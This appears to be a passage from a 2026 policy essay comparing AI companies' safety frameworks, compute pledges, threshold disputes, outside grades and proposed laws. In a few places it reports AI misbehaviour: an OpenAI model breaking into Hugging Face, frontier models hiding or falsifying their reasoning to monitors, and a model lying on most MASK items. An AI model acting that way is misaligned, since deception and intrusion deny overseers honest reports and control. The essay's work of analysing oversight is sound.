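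How much OpenAI's pledge helps also depends on whether safety learning is determined by the share of compute spent on it or the amount. In Gan's model it is the share, so a lab learns more slowly if its total compute doubles while its safety compute stays the same. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 would then contribute less each year as the company's total grew. In Jensen and colleagues' model it is the amount, and the same chips remain as useful unless more capable systems are harder to make safe. Nobody has measured which model is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether a safety target should be a share or an amount.

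The model has no rival labs that react, and its lab follows the regulator's allocation by assumption. The model therefore can't show whether a company would choose to keep such a promise.

### Whether spending shares behave like adaptive targets

In the invented example of a company whose safety target sank towards its rivals' 4%, the decline was easy to see because the table gave both the target and the spending for every period. No leading AI company seems to have published both. OpenAI announced a target but did not report its spending, and Anthropic reported one week of spending, with no target.

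OpenAI's pledge fits the Cyert and March rule only loosely, because the rule would predict a lower number after the reported shortfall. OpenAI kept the number at 20% and changed what that figure measured, which looks more like Levitt and March's warning that managers can redefine success. A more charitable explanation is that the original pledge served one team's purpose, and once OpenAI had closed that team, it needed a promise that applied to the whole company. That explanation would have been much easier to believe if OpenAI had published a definition and reported a yearly figure under it.

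The 20% monitoring overhead resulted from OpenAI's choice of monitors, not from a spending target. If engineers found a way to catch the same incidents with a 5% overhead, safety spending would fall without making anyone less safe, but the improvement would count as a cut under an input target.

Anthropic's 6% can't settle the matter, because it covers a single week and adaptation is a change over time. A large training run could have lowered the share that week, and a round of safety tests before a launch could have raised it. Rapid growth in research compute could also lower the share. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If its research compute kept doubling at that rate while its safety compute stayed the same, the share would be about 3% by January 2027.

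*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to expect such growth. If research progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45, using AI to double labour makes an extra unit of compute about 46% more productive. The company would have to double its research compute to bring that productivity back to its original level. As AI speeds up research, capability teams will therefore have a stronger case for more chips. Safety teams can make the same case if AI speeds up their work as much, but the safety share may still fall even if the company grants both groups' requests.

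To tell adaptation from growth, an outsider would need both the amount and the share of safety compute over several periods, under a constant definition. Rivals' figures would help too, since the Cyert and March rule gives them a weight. Until September 2026, a company could only guess at a rival's safety share or ask staff it had hired from that rival. Anthropic's share is now the one public figure available for comparison, and it uses an unusually strict definition. A rival that counts dual-purpose work could start with a 17% share, halve its safety compute and still report a higher share than Anthropic.

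## Comparisons across companies: who keeps to the thresholds, and what the law adds

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened some of their thresholds as their models approached them, but became stricter in other ways. Two companies are too few to show whether AI companies in general behave like this. Other companies publish less about their decisions, so most of the evidence about them comes from the wording of their frameworks and a few disputed releases.

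### What the twelve frameworks promise

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, and eleven describe how the company protects its model weights. Only seven include a promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Magic and xAI have thresholds but no such promise, even though a model can appear to fall below almost any threshold if the company doesn't test it thoroughly.

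The frameworks also differ in what the company would halt if its safeguards weren't ready.

| What the company would halt | Companies, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Both release and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Release only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Halting a release protects people from customers who misuse a model, but not from a stolen model or one that misbehaves during testing, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face.

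METR recorded whether each framework contained each element, but the wording it counted as a "yes" varies a good deal. Meta promises that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and it can't reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The comparison also predates Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment, so Anthropic, the best-known company in the first row, probably no longer belongs there.

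Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. Under a literal reading, a model that is no more helpful than a rival's wouldn't meet the threshold, so the threshold could rise with every release by another company. Plover's maker avoided this problem by choosing a fixed baseline.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three leading companies made their safeguards depend partly on their rivals'. Anthropic added its adjustment clause in October. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, had published its framework in May 2024 and released a second version in February 2025. In the second version, it warned that it might follow the framework's protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI added an adjustment clause in April.

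Google DeepMind's version was the loosest of the three. The company set itself no conditions comparable to OpenAI's, so outsiders might never learn that it had used the exception.

This looks like the convergence that the Cyert and March rule predicts, with each company giving some weight to its peers, but it may have other causes. The companies read one another's frameworks, and each could easily have thought independently of the argument that one careful company can't protect the world alone. They also didn't converge on everything. By its third version, in September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. Google DeepMind loosened other parts of its framework, such as the threshold for AI research, which it reworded to refer to "historical rates".

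### Disputes about whether a rule applied

Most evidence about whether companies keep to their thresholds comes from critics. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. These cases show what companies say when challenged, but not how often they keep their promises, because people don't report uneventful launches to a campaign group.

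The clearest case is xAI. Like the other Seoul signatories, it had promised a framework by February 2025, but the document it published that month was mostly placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay. The new version set an unusually exact threshold. xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that measures how often a model lies.

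One week later, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. If xAI thought the test was unsuitable for coding models, it could have included that exception in the document it had published a week before.

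xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three percentage points either way, so 49% is hardly different from 51%. One score just under a limit doesn't prove that xAI aimed for it, but an exact threshold gives a company something exact to aim for.

The disputes about Google concern which model it had tested. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in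 performance.

When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing ones applied. It later said it had done further tests, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept the safety part of its promise without publishing the results.

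The OpenAI case is a dispute over what one requirement means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High in cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against misbehaviour by a model in that class. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability for which it had no robust test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Later that year another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of misbehaviour such safeguards are meant to prevent.

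In these disputes, each of the three companies kept its threshold unchanged and argued that the rule didn't cover the model in question. A reader who compared only successive versions of the documents, as Zhu did, would miss these arguments. Gaba and Joseph describe other firms interpreting poor results in similarly favourable ways. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate lower returns. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment fits that prediction, but the other companies found it easier to keep their policies and interpret them in their own favour.

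### Outside grades

Several groups grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of outside experts to grade them in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company received higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The nonprofit SaferAI grades only the companies' safety frameworks, by comparing them with risk management in other industries. In its 2025 study of twelve companies, scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

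These grades are useful for comparing how much the companies disclose and how carefully they have planned, but much less useful for predicting how a company will behave. Anthropic had the joint highest grade in December 2025 and dropped its pause commitment two months later. The absolute scores also depend on the graders' choice of criteria. A score of 35% doesn't mean that a framework is 35% safe, and a small company with weak models may pose no danger even if it has no framework.

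Grades could still affect behaviour if engineers and customers pay attention to them, since a race to the top requires outsiders who can recognise unsafe practices. But when grades are based on documents, the easiest way for a company to raise its grade is to write better documents.

### What staff say about unreleased models

People inside the companies know things that graders don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared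 the companies would put profit first.

Interviews with two dozen people can establish that a serious disagreement exists, especially when many of them describe it separately. They can't establish how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. Worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and readers can't tell how senior the sources are or whether they work on safety. The interviews also produce specific claims that others can check. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei confirmed some of the reporting a week later, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

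The companies didn't deny the problem. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Both companies are discussing whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Frameworks that halt only releases would not restrict this internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills.

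Mills's sources also described a problem for any threshold that relies on tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, so a weak test result may come from a weak model or from one that is concealing what it can do.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Three sets of rules now cover the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a framework, as Gallagher explains. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act accept similar obligations.

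None of the three sets the level of ability at which a company must stop. California's law refers to the thresholds "used by" the developer, so the developer chooses them. The developer can also change them, provided it publishes its reasons within thirty days. The law therefore requires developers to disclose changes to their thresholds but doesn't prevent them, and the public may learn of a change only after the model is released.

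The European code goes a little further. Companies must define measurable tiers of risk, and for each kind of risk at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. This keeps a company from running out of thresholds, but the company still chooses where to put the next one. OpenAI's compliance document, for instance, has three tiers for cyberattacks. The top tier is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold, which OpenAI judged Astra to have met. If Astra has also reached that tier, the code calls for OpenAI to define a higher one.

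The law has had more effect on which disasters companies must consider. OpenAI's compliance document covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the one for severe harm in its voluntary framework.

The legal documents are weaker than the voluntary ones in other respects. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. The framework has tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's compliance document prohibits releasing a model with unacceptable risks but, unlike its voluntary framework, does not explicitly require a halt to development. It also applies to internal models only in some cases.

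The detailed promises are mostly in documents that the companies don't present as their legal frameworks, so a company may be able to abandon one without using the thirty-day procedure. For example, Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, and an auditor who checked the compliance framework would have found nothing wrong when Anthropic dropped it.

There has been little enforcement. Gallagher puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which is about what the company in the earlier example, losing $300 million from a three-month delay, would lose in seven hours. The law also provides no independent check on whether a company followed its framework. VandeHei and Allen, writing on 2 December 2026, found no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown.

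In Europe, the difficulty is finding out what happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a duty to report serious incidents that depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository. It hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Regulators can't judge whether a threshold was too loose if they don't hear about the failures.

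Some people think the laws are right to leave the thresholds to the companies. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees about the legislators but not that technologists should lead. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, and no company writes the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. This would suit safety thresholds well because the experts setting them would not be the people who want to launch the model. But competing bodies might win customers by being lenient.

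### Proposals for common thresholds

The companies have begun to ask for shared rules. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord relies on the companies to hold themselves to it.

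Anthropic had already proposed legislation in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require safety frameworks, and would also require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. To stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. Under the proposal, the government could also block risky models, and federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict. By contrast, the White House had recommended in March that federal law override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks.

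On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still believes in a race to the top. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it describes a pressure that the race models leave out. He no longer thinks a race to the top is enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his reason, that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

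Each of the five principles addresses a failure that appears in the race models.

| Principle | What a law would require | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Corner-cutting pays when outsiders rarely discover it |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed bodies, and government power to block training or release | A less careful rival can overtake the leader |
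| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access that employees have | Companies can race in secret |
| Speed limits | A wait before a much stronger model may help to build its successor | Rivals slow down only partway when one company holds back |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast AI advances across the industry | Companies that would all prefer to slow down keep racing |

The power to block a model matters most for release thresholds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 can sustain a safety level of only 0.4. If it promised 0.6 on its own, the runner-up would overtake it with a level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster would still be about 60%. If a law instead forbids every company to go below 0.6, the runner-up cannot legally overtake a leader at 0.8, because it would have to go more than 0.2 below the leader to win. The chance of disaster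 then falls to 20%. A common minimum therefore raises the leader's safety level above the minimum by the size of its lead.

This assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that the law reaches every serious competitor, but the law wouldn't reach Chinese companies. Amodei would therefore combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection of weights and research secrets. In the model, these measures would widen the lead, so rivals outside the law would matter less.

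The length of the wait makes a large difference. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. If a company takes four months to develop its next model, its newest model can help with only the last month of the work after a 90-day wait, but with three and a half months of it after a 14-day wait. Anthropic's choice of the shorter wait suggests it thinks it can't wait much longer unless other companies do too.

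OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Its two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive threshold. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common requirements for continued scaling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

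A check that every company had to pass would be the same remedy as the legal minimum of 0.6, because no company could gain by skipping it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI left open both the threshold and what would count as passing. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. A regulator could use perplexity to decide when to examine a model, but would need another way to judge whether the safeguards work.

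The word "evolving" creates another difficulty, because OpenAI wants the limits to rise as human abilities grow and as confidence in safety improves. If "people" means people working with the latest AI, every release would raise human abilities and therefore the limit. Downes calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair warning about the first principle but too harsh on the second, which would be a real constraint if someone other than the developer set the pass mark.

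A shared check also needs someone who can enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework that would require a government body, CAISI, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block the release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore let models through by missing deadlines. Amodei's proposal avoids this in principle, because the government could block a release. It would also need a defined procedure, which he wants so that officials don't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

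### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many businesses building small custom models could not.

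Carney (2026) had gone further in September, arguing in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the big companies don't need to capture the rules because they wrote them. Noah (2026), from the other side of politics, argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* that regulation is necessary but shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Safety advocates, according to VandeHei and Allen, reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove the safeguards. A simpler reply is that Amodei's principles are aimed at frontier models. Whether they burden a business with a small custom model depends on where the law sets the threshold for frontier models, and Congress could set it high. Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that covers a handful of companies at first and gradually expands to everyone else.

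A rule's effect is also a separate question from the motive behind it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer competitors means more safety, so a rule that kept out new rivals could both enrich the leading companies and reduce the danger. In exchange, the public would face higher prices and more concentrated power. Noah's objection is more relevant here than Sacks's, because legislators can adopt a company's idea without letting the company choose the thresholds.

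In September, Sacks also argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He is right that they can, since Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and OpenAI paused training twice. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, and its rivals have little reason to follow.

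A federal AI law may not come soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.
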